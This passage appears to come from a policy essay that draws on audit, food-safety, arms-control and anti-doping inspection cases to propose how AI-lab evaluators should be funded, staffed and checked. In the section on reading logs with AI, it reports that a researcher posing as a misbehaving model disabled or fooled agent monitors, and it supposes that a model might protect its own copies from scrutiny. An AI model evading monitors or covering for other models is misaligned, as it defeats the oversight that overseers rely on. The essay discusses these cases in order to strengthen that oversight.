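A parallel experiment suggests that extra visits alone achieve less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same team, describes how retired government staff raised inspections at randomly chosen plants from two to four a year. The regulator cited more of those plants for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The estimated reduction was about 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest benefit remains possible. The team recommended that Gujarat assign auditors at random, fix their fees and pay for back-checks. In 2015 the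 regulator introduced random assignment across the state.

### Food auditors hired by the plant

American food companies often require their suppliers to pass a private audit, which the supplier pays for. In 2008 an auditor from the firm AIB International rated the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". According to the New York Times, the company knew he was coming and he had less than a day to check the whole plant. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella.

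Within a year, the company's peanut products had caused a salmonella outbreak with more than 700 confirmed illnesses and nine deaths. Investigators found that the company had knowingly shipped contaminated food, and in 2015 its former chief executive was sentenced to 28 years in prison. Nestlé, which as a buyer would suffer if the peanuts were bad, had sent its own auditors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006 and turned it down as a supplier both times.

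Something similar happened at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado. In July 2011 an auditor working for a subcontractor of the firm Primus Labs gave the farm's packing house 96 points out of 100. The farm had recently stopped using disinfectant in its wash water. The auditor noted the lack of disinfectant, but this made little difference to the score. Listeria from the farm's melons infected at least 147 people that summer, and 33 of them died.

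The auditors in both failures also had poor checklists and skills, so who paid them may not be the whole explanation. Primus's auditor was scoring the farm against an agreed list, and federal guidance on washing melons was not binding. An equally hurried and ill-informed auditor on a government salary might have missed the same things. The Nestlé comparison suggests that who pays does matter, because a buyer has a reason to pay for a good auditor while a supplier has a reason to pay for a quick one, but it is only one comparison.

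Both failures came to light because people fell ill and health officials traced the food back to its source. The peanut outbreak helped persuade Congress to overhaul food safety law in January 2011, before the Jensen outbreak. Under the new law, the Food and Drug Administration set up a scheme for private auditors who certify foreign food plants. Those auditors must arrive unannounced and report serious dangers to the agency at once, and they cannot be paid until they have finished the report or issued the certificate. But the plant still picks the auditor, and the scheme does not cover ordinary private audits of American suppliers.

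### Inspectors who took money on the side

Inspectors on a public payroll don't need to please a client, but they can still take bribes. At Hunts Point, the wholesale produce market in the Bronx, federal inspectors judged the condition of fruit and vegetables from distant growers. If a load had deteriorated, the wholesaler could demand a lower price. Wholesalers paid inspectors, typically $50 a time, to downgrade good produce. If that cut the price of a $10,000 load by 10%, the grower lost $1,000.

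The scheme ended because the FBI caught one inspector early in 1999 and he agreed to record his dealings with the wholesalers. In October agents arrested eight inspectors and people from the wholesale firms. The Department of Agriculture later revoked several of the firms' trading licences. Growers could always ask for a second inspection, but the same office, where bribery was widespread, would normally carry it out. In Gujarat, by contrast, the back-checkers came from outside institutions.

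Doping control officers in weightlifting have faced similar allegations. In January 2020 the German broadcaster ARD aired a documentary, partly filmed with a hidden camera, which claimed among other things that officers had taken cash to accept urine that did not come from the athlete. The International Weightlifting Federation commissioned an inquiry by the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren, who reported that June. The case against the officers rested mainly on insiders' accounts, so it is hard to say how common such payments were. McLaren's best-documented findings concerned the federation's leadership. He could not account for $10.4 million, national federations had paid doping fines in cash to the president, and the federation's records contained 40 positive tests that it had not acted on. Honest officers would not have changed the outcome of those 40 cases, because the federation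 hid the results after the laboratory had found the drugs. The president resigned during the inquiry and later received a lifetime ban, and the federation handed its anti-doping work to the independent International Testing Agency.

Election observers can cost more to win over, but no laboratory test can contradict their reports. The European Stability Initiative, a think tank, reported in 2012 that Azerbaijan was courting members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, which sends observers to elections. A source in Azerbaijan said that 10 to 12 key friends in the assembly each got about half a kilogram of caviar, worth some €1,300 a kilogram, at each of its four sessions a year. Members who visited Baku could expect silk carpets, gold, silver and money.

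At Azerbaijan's presidential election in October 2013, the assembly's delegation and one from the European Parliament jointly praised a "free, fair and transparent" process around election day. The OSCE's election office, which had a larger team that had been in the country for weeks, rated the count bad or very bad in 58% of the polling stations where its observers saw it. Not everyone who praised the election had taken gifts, and politicians on a short visit see less, but comparing the two reports works like a back-check, and they disagreed badly.

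The assembly took years to act on the allegations. It set up an independent investigation in 2017, and in 2018, five years after the election, the investigators reported strong suspicions of corruption among current and former members. The assembly then banned more than a dozen former members from its premises for life and tightened its rules on gifts and conflicts of interest.

In each of these cases, sick consumers, a wiretap, journalists or a think tank exposed the problem, not the inspectorate's own routine checks. An AI lab's evaluator could be wrong for a long time before anything similar exposed the error, because many of the failures that evaluators look for harm no one until they are serious.

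### Who pays the AI evaluators

The evaluators now working inside AI companies have very different financial arrangements, and critics have found fault with all the main ones.

METR, which has the team at Anthropic, relies mainly on donations and says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens". AI companies meter and sell the use of their models in tokens, so free tokens are a gift of their main product. Gyges argues that an organisation that takes tokens worth millions of dollars is not financially independent, but does not suspect METR of reselling them.

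*Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March and used $600,000 worth of credits. METR wasn't paying for the usage, and nobody noticed for weeks. Poor monitoring may partly explain the delay, but the theft also gives some idea of the size of METR's allowance, since a small one would have run out.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged that free model access creates a conflicting incentive. Some companies provide it for specific evaluations and others for METR's research in general. The general research access seems more worrying, because a company could withdraw it without openly obstructing an inspection, and METR would then have to pay for access or drop some of its projects. There is no public evidence that any company has threatened to do this.

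Gyges also describes donations that may link METR to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of nonprofit work on AI safety, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation that spun out METR. METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits being unable to prove it. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and several METR employees used to work at Coefficient.

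Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds the same pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations including METR. Many of its members grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and people move between the AI companies, the charities and the evaluators. One METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, now an assessor at OpenAI, and the head of another member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' shareholders funded the charities that paid for those companies' inspections.

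That comparison is useful but incomplete. The Gujarat auditors lied because they could lose a client by reporting honestly. METR's donors would lose money from an honest report about Anthropic only if it lowered the value of their shares, and many of them donate because they fear AI will be dangerous, so they may well welcome bad news. They probably influence which risks evaluators study more than whether a particular finding is true. An evaluator with such donors might look hard for a model that deceives its developers and spend little time on other issues, such as labour practices. Friendship may also influence evaluators, and rules about money do not address it.

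METR's published policy addresses some of these points. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. Barnes had earlier said that it accepted some donations from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it has not removed. Its test is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good standard, but METR applies it to itself. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap and give readers a second opinion.

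Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) sets out a plan in which Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says the money should come from a pool or from governments. Neither kind of funding yet exists for this purpose. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

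On the day of that announcement, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that an embedded evaluator should do no other significant business with the company it evaluates. Accenture fails that condition. Anthropic has a looser criterion, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

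A client that provides little of a large firm's revenue can still matter enormously to the office that inspects it. Enron, the energy company whose fraud came to light in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a hugely important client for the Houston office, where the auditors worked. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation, so the share of Faculty's income that will come from Anthropic matters more than Accenture's total size.

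Apollo Research, which has a team at OpenAI, openly charges for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks for a fair market fee, refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules prevent the crudest abuses, but they don't remove the incentive that corrupted the Gujarat auditors, who could lose future work over an unfavorable result even if their contracts didn't tie the fee to it.

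An evaluator may also hope that the company it evaluates will buy it. OpenAI has reportedly shown interest in buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, took part in Goodfire's 2025 funding round. A purchase by OpenAI would break the Forum's condition that AI companies should not own their evaluators. Even if no purchase happens, a start-up's owners have a reason to avoid annoying a company that might pay a lot for it. This matters less for Goodfire, which is more of a consultant, but a contract for real inspection should forbid any purchase, investment or talks about either until a few years after the work ends.

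### What a central pool would need

Anthropic has said that pooled funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly. The Gujarat experiment offers a model, but Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms with similar skills and a simple thing to measure. AI has a handful of specialist organisations, and they don't all do the same work.

Suppose four organisations can competently check whether a model is undermining its developers' controls. One sells software to the company being inspected, another has a board member who used to work there, and a third wants to be bought by it. Excluding those three would leave only one organisation, so there would be no point in choosing by lottery. The number of people is also a problem. If five companies each hosted two teams of six, they would need 60 evaluators, and METR has about 35 employees, including those who do no evaluations. Apollo Research's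 *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources.

Random assignment is difficult when evaluators are scarce, but it can still provide its main benefit. It helped in Gujarat because plants could no longer choose or dismiss their auditors. A company would also lose that power if an outside body assigned it one of only three evaluators for a fixed two-year term. The outside body could instead draw individuals rather than organisations, mixing people from several employers in each team. It would exclude evaluators with a conflict of interest only from inspecting the companies concerned. A company could object to a named person for a stated reason, but it would have no say in the replacement.

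Money looks easier to find than people. If 60 evaluators cost $600,000 each per year with overheads, the total would be $36 million, or about $43 million with a fifth added for back-checks. By comparison, Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its partnership with Accenture. The pool should also pay for model usage, or the companies should have to give every evaluator a fixed usage allowance that companies cannot cut. Either would deal with the problem of METR's free tokens.

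The companies could fund the pool themselves if the payments were compulsory and someone else decided how to spend them. American banks already pay fees that fund their supervision, but the system was weak because lenders could choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis. An AI pool would have the same flaw if companies could choose among several accredited pools, or if a company that disliked a report could stop paying.

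Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy. A second team can rerun a test on the same saved copy of a model and compare the results, as long as the company keeps the copy and the logs. But many of an embedded evaluator's conclusions are judgements, such as whether a company's monitoring is good enough, and two competent teams may reasonably disagree about them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative: whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. At an AI lab, the pool could arrange with a few senior people to switch off monitoring on a small, harmless set of model copies. An evaluator who certified that monitoring covered everything would have failed the test. The company would have to cooperate, and if it knew where the fault was, it could tip off an evaluator it liked, so the pool would have to choose the fault and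 keep the timing to itself.

Accuracy bonuses would probably do more harm than good at first. If pay depended on agreeing with a second team, evaluators might leave out the unusual findings that make their presence worthwhile. The Forum's ban on rewards contingent on findings might also rule out such bonuses, although it is presumably meant to stop payment for favourable reports. Bonuses for catching planted faults would be safer, since everyone would agree afterwards on the right answer.

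Rechecking could start before there is a pool of inspectors. At OpenAI, METR and Apollo are both looking for misbehaviour that arises during training, and each could recheck a random fifth of the other's findings. OpenAI would have to let them share data and publish any disagreement. The two groups belong to the same professional community, so neither would be as independent a checker as Gujarat's engineering colleges were, but nobody is known to be rechecking either group's work now.

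## Hiring enough inspectors for the work

An honest inspector with a firm right of entry still needs enough time to look. Suppose an agency has a legal duty to visit 1,000 plants a year and ten inspectors who can each make 100 two-day visits, which is just enough. If four inspectors leave and nobody replaces them, the duty stays the same and the agency has to cut back somewhere. It can visit 600 plants and postpone the rest, shorten the average visit to little more than a day, send trainees on some visits, or count visits where the inspector couldn't get in.

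Whichever it chooses, every plant is still officially subject to inspection, and its customers may feel as reassured as before, whereas abolishing the inspectorate would alarm people.

### American food inspectors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees nearly 80% of the country's food supply, and a 2011 law set how often it must inspect. *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 report by Congress's auditors (GAO, 2025), found that the agency missed its domestic inspection targets every year from 2018 to 2023 and fell far short of its foreign target. *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities*, a June 2025 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2025), found much the same. The latest count of foreign inspections is in the Associated Press article *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026).

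| Food facilities | Legal target | Result | Shortfall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, in the US | One inspection every 3 years | 74% on time, 2021–2023 | 26% | HHS OIG |
| Other, in the US | One inspection every 5 years | 66% on time, 2019–2023 | 34% | HHS OIG |
| Foreign | 19,200 inspections a year | 1,140 in fiscal 2025 | 94% | GAO, Perrone |

The pandemic explains some of this, but the decline outlasted it. The FDA inspected 12,595 American facilities in 2017 and 10,151 in 2023, a fall of 19%, while the number of facilities it had to cover grew by more than 5,000.

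The target of 19,200 foreign inspections a year was probably never realistic. At about $38,700 each, they would cost some $743 million a year, nearly five times what the FDA spent on all its domestic food inspections in 2023. In May 2023 the agency estimated that 4,695 foreign inspections a year would be about right, but according to GAO it didn't send that figure to Congress or use it in its own planning. The 2025 total was less than a quarter of even this lower number. An unrealistic target also does some harm, because once people stop taking it seriously, the agency is under less pressure to explain why the real number fell by another 17%.

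The domestic totals also overstate how many inspections took place. Nearly a third of the inspections that the FDA counted towards its domestic targets were only attempts, in which the investigator found the facility closed for the season or out of business. Some failed attempts are inevitable when visits are unannounced, and they help keep the list of facilities up to date. But HHS OIG found that 88% of the 8,732 facilities that were temporarily closed when an investigator visited had no actual inspection afterwards between 2017 and 2023.

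Meanwhile, the share of inspected facilities where the FDA identified significant violations fell from 1.8% in 2017 to 0.6% in 2023. Cleaner plants could explain the drop, but so could hurried or inexperienced investigators. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA find out which it was, and still lists that recommendation and the other three it made as unimplemented.

The FDA had 432 food investigators in July 2024, 90% of the number it was allowed. Nearly a quarter were already eligible to retire, and a new investigator takes about two years to train. By mid-2025 almost one in five posts was vacant, and around 40% were vacant in the group that inspects infant formula plants and other critical foods, according to unnamed officials in CBS News' *FDA food inspector vacancies near 20% after Trump hiring freeze*. A health department spokeswoman told CBS that the agency was ensuring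 that "all facilities are reviewed within mandated timeframes", though a month earlier the FDA had told the inspector general that it had nearly 90 vacancies and that reduced capacity was making its job harder.

Perrone put the workforce at just over 420 in September 2026, with 10% to 15% of posts chronically unfilled. The administration spared inspectors from its layoffs but cut more than half of the staff who booked their travel, so inspectors now arrange most of their own flights and hotels. The administration is also trying out one-day inspections. Former officials say these are no substitute for a traditional inspection, which can take a week or more if there are serious problems to document.

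The FDA believes that lettuce from a farm in Guanajuato, Mexico, caused the large outbreak of the parasite cyclospora in the summer of 2026. The United States had more than 15,700 confirmed cases by August, according to OPB's *Record cyclosporiasis outbreak tests the response of a 'weakened' health system* (2026). FDA inspectors had last visited the farm in 2019, but this is weak evidence that more inspections would have prevented the outbreak, since a parasite can easily arrive after the inspector has left, and Mexican authorities say they found no trace of it there. The month that inspectors took to reach the farm after the recall is stronger evidence of a shortage. The same inspectors make routine visits and handle emergencies, so an agency with too few of them will be late for both.

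### Meat plants cannot ignore a missing inspector

A different agency, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), inspects meat and poultry. Its permanent field staff fell from 7,643 to 7,259 in the year to September 2025, according to USDA's budget notes for 2027. That was 329 (about 4%) fewer than the 7,588 it planned to have in 2026.

*FSIS Staffing Losses Put Small Meat Processing at Risk* (Zaks, 2026), written for the National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, an advocacy group, gives a more alarming count. Between January 2025 and June 2026 the agency lost 786 inspectors and veterinarians, or 11%. It lost 56% of its food inspectors, the grade that examines animals and carcasses, and 27% of its veterinarians. The 56% may overstate the problem. USDA's table shows that the lower grades shrank while one middle grade grew by 170 people, which suggests that the agency promoted some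 of the missing food inspectors. The loss of veterinarians is harder to dismiss, because they supervise the inspectors and do work that the inspectors can't.

It is not clear that meat has become less safe. Investigate Midwest's *After USDA cuts, complaints over food safety spike* (2026) reported that consumer complaints rose from 1,443 to 2,016 in 2025, but news about staff cuts could prompt people to complain. The agency also completed 863 in-depth reviews of plants' safety systems that year, 62% more than the year before.

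A slaughterhouse can't run without its inspector, so if nobody turns up, the owner loses a day's production and calls a member of Congress. A factory that the FDA hasn't visited for six years can keep running, so its owner has no reason to complain. An AI law could similarly forbid a company to start its largest training runs while a required inspection post is empty. The company would then want the inspectorate to have enough staff. It might also press for quick, undemanding inspectors, so the inspectorate would need to set its own hiring standards.

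Pressure from a customer can also keep inspectors in place. Canada is cutting back inspections at meat plants, and a federal union has warned that this puts food safety at risk, according to The Canadian Press' *Changes to inspection rules at food plants putting safety at risk* (2026). But plants that sell to the United States still get daily inspections because American import rules require them, according to a version of the story on Cedar News. Canadian shoppers have no comparable influence over their own government's staffing.

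### Nuclear and anti-doping budgets

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. It has no yearly quota like the FDA's, so the closest measure of a shortfall is how its budget compares with its workload. According to the IAEA's annual reports, the nuclear material under its safeguards grew by about a third between 2010 and 2023. Its regular safeguards budget rose from around €120 million to around €150 million, roughly in line with inflation, so it had about a quarter less in real terms to spend on each unit of material.

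That overstates the strain somewhat. Much of the extra material is spent fuel in storage, which inspectors can monitor cheaply with cameras and seals. Member states also add voluntary contributions to the budget, though a donor can attach conditions or stop paying. A tight budget hurts most when something unexpected happens, such as a new agreement with Iran that needs experienced inspectors within weeks.

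A government has used its dues to put pressure on the World Anti-Doping Agency, which gets half its funding from governments and half from the Olympic movement. In January 2025 the United States announced that it would not pay its $3.6 million for 2024, about 6% of the agency's budget. The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so in principle a missing dollar can cost the agency two. The Americans were angry at how the agency had handled 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive in 2021 and went on competing, and they wanted an outside audit. They may have been right about the swimmers, and they were demanding more rigour, but the threat of losing dues still puts pressure on the agency much as the threat of losing a client puts pressure on an auditor.

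National anti-doping agencies organise much of the testing, and their resources vary widely. The American agency spends roughly $30 million a year. Jamaica officially had a national testing programme throughout the months before the 2012 London Olympics, but Renée Anne Shirley, who had run its agency, wrote in Sports Illustrated in 2013 that it had carried out only one out-of-competition test between February 2012 and the start of the Games that July. Jamaican athletes won 12 medals there. The international athletics federation ran its own tests on leading sprinters, and the gap in national testing does not show that any of the Jamaican athletes doped.

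### Tired inspectors and cheap reminders

A manager who is short of staff will be tempted to add another visit to each inspector's day. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel's study of about 12,000 food safety inspections in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, found that inspectors cited roughly 4% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They cited about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They also became stricter after seeing a badly run establishment.

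Ibanez and Toffel allowed for differences between inspectors and between establishments, so it is unlikely that the cleaner kitchens happened to be inspected later in the day. We can't tell from the data whether tired inspectors overlook violations or see them and don't record them. An inspector who had already worked three hours that day would record about 11% fewer violations. An agency could recover some of the missing violations at no extra cost by inspecting the riskiest sites first each morning and limiting the hours of inspection in a day.

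Florida gained about as much by giving its restaurant inspectors handheld computers. Until late 2003, they filled in a two-page paper form with 55 broad categories of violation. The computers prompted them with about 1,000 specific violations and let them look up a restaurant's past reports. Jin and Lee found in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (2013) that inspectors recorded 11.3% more violations the first time they took the new device to a restaurant.

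A rise in recorded violations could mean dirtier restaurants or sharper inspectors. To tell which, Jin and Lee looked at the first visit with the device. The restaurant didn't know the device was coming and had presumably cleaned as much as usual, so the extra violations came from better detection. On later visits the number fell by 5.4% for each previous visit with the device, which suggests that restaurants responded by cleaning up. That figure is an upper limit on the improvement, because inspectors who expected cleaner kitchens may have looked less hard. Jin and Lee also estimate that permanent use of the device would cut the chance of a restaurant-related outbreak in a given county and fortnight by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 4.5%. This estimate is based on a correlation, so it deserves less weight than the finding about detection.

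The device combined reminders with past reports, so we can't tell from the study how much each helped. But the improvement is unusually cheap, and evaluators at AI labs could adopt it right away. Their prompts would have to be specific, such as "Which copies of the model started this week without monitoring?", because an evaluator could answer yes to "Is monitoring adequate?" without looking. A checklist can also give false comfort if it gives little weight to what matters most, as at Jensen Farms.

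### How many people an AI lab needs

METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI for four months. Both companies employ thousands. At a company with 4,000 staff, a team of six would mean one evaluator for about every 670 people. That ratio is low but not absurdly so, given that an American nuclear plant typically has at least two resident inspectors for 500 to 1,000 workers.

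The comparison makes the AI teams look better staffed than they are, though. Specialists in regional offices back up the resident nuclear inspectors, and a reactor changes slowly. AI companies change their systems all the time. AI agents were also already doing significant engineering inside the companies in early 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and could finish some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. An evaluator can learn about an engineer's work by talking to them, but has to read records of what an agent did. A small team can still answer a narrow question well, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed suggests, but it can't monitor everything.

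Hiring more inspectors means competing with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these figures, and the upper end surely applies to few people. Even so, the gap is much wider than in arms control, where inspectors usually come from fields with few lucrative private jobs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn about the chemical weapons organisation's seven-year limit on employment, which already drives out experienced people.

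Some people will take a large pay cut to do work they think matters, at least for a few years. METR credits strong interest from candidates, as well as generous donors, for its recent hiring of researchers from leading doctoral programmes. But an organisation that needs a dozen such people can find them much more easily than an inspectorate that needs a hundred.

Suppose five developers each have 12 inspection posts, and inspectors lose 20% of their time to training and to handovers when they rotate between companies. Filling 12 posts then takes 15 people, so filling all 60 posts takes 75.

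- At $130,000 each, the top of the range for treaty inspectors, salaries come to $9.75 million a year.
- At $500,000 each, the bottom of the range for senior AI engineers, they come to $37.5 million.

The higher figure is only about a quarter of what the FDA spent on domestic food inspections in 2023, and saving $28 million by paying treaty salaries would probably be a false economy. The inspectorate has to recruit 15 inspectors a year if they stay for five years on average, but about 38 if companies hire them away after two, and it then loses far more of their time to training. There may not be that many suitable people each year who want the job.

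But not all 75 inspectors need to be elite engineers. Some of the work is interviewing staff, tracing whether an alarm led to any action, and comparing written procedures with what happened on a given night. A good bank examiner or accident investigator could do much of this after some training. It would make sense to pay close to market rates for perhaps a third of the posts and recruit the rest from other kinds of inspection.

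### Using AI to read the logs

Even 15 people can't read everything a company's agents write, so inspectors will have to use AI to search the logs. The companies already monitor their agents this way. Their systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but METR found that the systems varied in quality. METR's researcher at Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The researcher's private notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had been able to read them. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because a monitor can read their written reasoning. An inspector's AI should therefore see the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

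Choosing which AI to use is difficult because the most capable model available may belong to the company under inspection. An evaluator at Anthropic, for example, might use Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. A model disposed to protect its copies could ignore evidence against them, and even a model without that disposition may miss a fault it shares. The company could also see the evaluators' searches and work out what they suspect.

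A rival's model would avoid most of these problems, but no company will want to send its confidential logs to a competitor. Inspectors could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines inside the building. The logs would stay on site, and nobody at the company would see the searches. Such a model may be less capable than the company's best, so it would probably miss more. Running both models and reading the cases where they disagree looks better than relying on either alone.

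Whatever they use, inspectors should measure how much misconduct it misses. They could plant 100 doctored logs, each containing a known kind of misconduct, among the real ones. If the model flags 92, it misses about 8% of that kind of misconduct, though the test is little evidence about kinds that nobody thought to plant. Inspectors should also read a random sample of the logs that the model passed as clean. If they read 300 and all are harmless, probably fewer than 1% of the passed logs contain misconduct. If the model passed ten million logs, that could still leave nearly 100,000 containing misconduct.

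## Arriving without warning and getting through the door

An inspectorate with enough people still has to decide how much warning to give before a visit. Notice lets the site have the right staff and records ready, and it helps inspectors avoid a long trip to a closed site. But the site can also use the time to repair a fault, hide evidence or rehearse answers. A repair is welcome if it lasts, as when a restaurant owner replaces a broken refrigerator before an inspection and customers benefit for years. If the cooks wash their hands properly only until the inspector leaves, though, she records a standard that the kitchen doesn't normally keep.

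With an hour's warning, a restaurant can get its cooks to wash their hands but probably can't replace its refrigerator. Surprise therefore matters most for evidence that people can change before an inspector reaches it.

### A short warning in Las Vegas

Many restaurants in Las Vegas are inside casinos, hotels and shopping malls, and health inspectors often check several of them in one unannounced visit. The first restaurant has almost no warning, but the others have time to hear that an inspector is in the building. Makofske used this difference to measure the effect of a short warning in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (2020).

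He studied 8,375 routine inspections of 1,312 restaurants between January 2014 and March 2020. Every restaurant in the sample had been inspected first at least once and later at least once, so he could compare each one with itself and account for the possibility that the restaurants inspectors usually visit first are dirtier. In the raw figures, first inspections produced 46% more demerits (penalty points) than later ones, but more than half of that gap disappeared when he compared each restaurant with itself.

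After he also adjusted for the inspector and the time of the visit, a restaurant received 20.8% more demerits when it was inspected first, or about 6.9 instead of 5.7. Inspectors cited 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning, and 14.5% more of the next most serious kind. On average, the later inspections began about 84 minutes after the inspector arrived in the building.

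Makofske then sorted the violations by how quickly staff could correct them. Restaurants that were inspected first had 26% more violations that a manager could prevent with a quick reminder, such as poor handwashing. For faults that nobody could fix the same day, such as bad plumbing or pests, the difference was only about 5%. One would expect this pattern if the warning caused the gap, whereas a tired inspector would presumably have missed some of both kinds. The result also held when Makofske counted only those later inspections that began within an hour of the start of the inspector's shift.

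Inspectors chose the order themselves, so they might have started with restaurants they thought had got worse. Makofske controlled for each restaurant's previous score and, separately, looked only at inspections by someone who had not done the restaurant's last one. The results were similar both times, so the inspectors' choice of order probably doesn't explain them, though only a random order would rule that out.

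The study can't show whether the news reached the later restaurants. If some of them never heard, a real warning has a larger effect than the reported 21%. The study also can't show what a full day's notice would do, or whether anybody fell ill because of violations inspectors missed.

Makofske suggests sending several inspectors to a large building together, which the health district has occasionally done. If one inspector spends a day checking four restaurants in a casino, only the first inspection is a surprise. Four inspectors who arrive together and take one restaurant each would surprise all four, without using more working hours in total.

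### Iraq's delays at the gate

A host that doesn't know when inspectors are coming can still gain time by keeping them outside. Iraq did this throughout the 1990s to UNSCOM, the commission the UN Security Council set up after the Gulf War to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had the right to inspect without notice, but a UN chronology lists many occasions when Iraq blocked or delayed its teams.

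- In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. They had reliable information that it held archives on banned weapons, and what they found inside suggested that somebody had removed items in the meantime.
- In March 1996 Iraq held up teams at five sites for as long as 17 hours. Inspectors who got into one site a day late reported that all the important documents had gone, according to the Washington Institute.
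- In September 1997 inspectors who were waiting to enter a site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping the ash in a river.

Iraq said it was protecting its security, sovereignty and dignity, and it accused the inspectors of spying, with some reason. In June 1996 UNSCOM's chairman agreed to special rules that let only four inspectors enter "sensitive" sites. In the autumn of 1997 Iraq declared a further category, "presidential sites", entirely closed. That December it agreed to admit larger teams to the sensitive sites and reduce the delays (United Nations, 1997), but it still would not open the presidential ones.

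Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, negotiated access to eight presidential sites in February 1998. UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, promised that the inspections would come without notice, according to RFE/RL's *Expert Teams Prepare For Full Iraq Inspections* (1998). But the United Nations' *Report of the Special Group established for entries into Iraqi presidential sites* (1998) shows that Iraq had more than a month to prepare. The inspectors went through about 1,000 buildings in eight days and found most of them empty. The buildings outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers.

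Iraq said it had cleared the buildings because it expected airstrikes, which is possible, since the United States had been threatening to bomb. The visits were also meant to survey the buildings rather than search them, and they gave inspectors a map for later. But Iraq had insisted that a senior diplomat be present in every building, which would have made any later surprise visit much harder to arrange.

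Iraq was still delaying inspectors that December. When they arrived unannounced at the headquarters of the ruling Baath Party, officials demanded a written list of what the inspectors were looking for, Inter Press Service reported. With that list, the officials would have known what to hide.

The Security Council repeatedly demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", but a refusal carried no automatic penalty. Each time, the Council had to agree on a response while Iraq kept the inspectors out. A fixed deadline would help. For example, if inspectors are still kept out after an hour, they could record a refusal, and the penalty could follow without a vote.

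Inspectors also need a rule that nothing moves while they wait. UNSCOM had one, and Iraq broke it at least twice in September 1997. UNSCOM could partly enforce the rule from the air. Its helicopters and an American U-2 aircraft photographed vehicles leaving sites during standoffs, so inspectors could show that trucks had left even when they never found what was on them.

But obstruction is poor evidence of what someone is hiding. Charles Duelfer, who led the experts at the presidential sites, took over the American search for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. He concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq did deceive UNSCOM about its programmes, but some of the later secrecy evidently protected other things. An inspectorate should penalise the delay itself and be much more cautious about guessing the reason for it.

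### Russian athletes who were hard to surprise

Doping control depends on surprise because some drugs leave the body quickly. An athlete who takes a small dose of EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells, may test clean a day later.

*The Independent Commission Report #1* (Pound, McLaren and Younger, 2015) found that Russia's national anti-doping agency had been giving athletes advance notice of its own tests. A second inquiry, in 2016, described officials swapping samples at the Sochi Winter Olympics, which made surprise irrelevant. After the first inquiry, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) declared the Russian agency non-compliant and asked the British agency to take over its testing.

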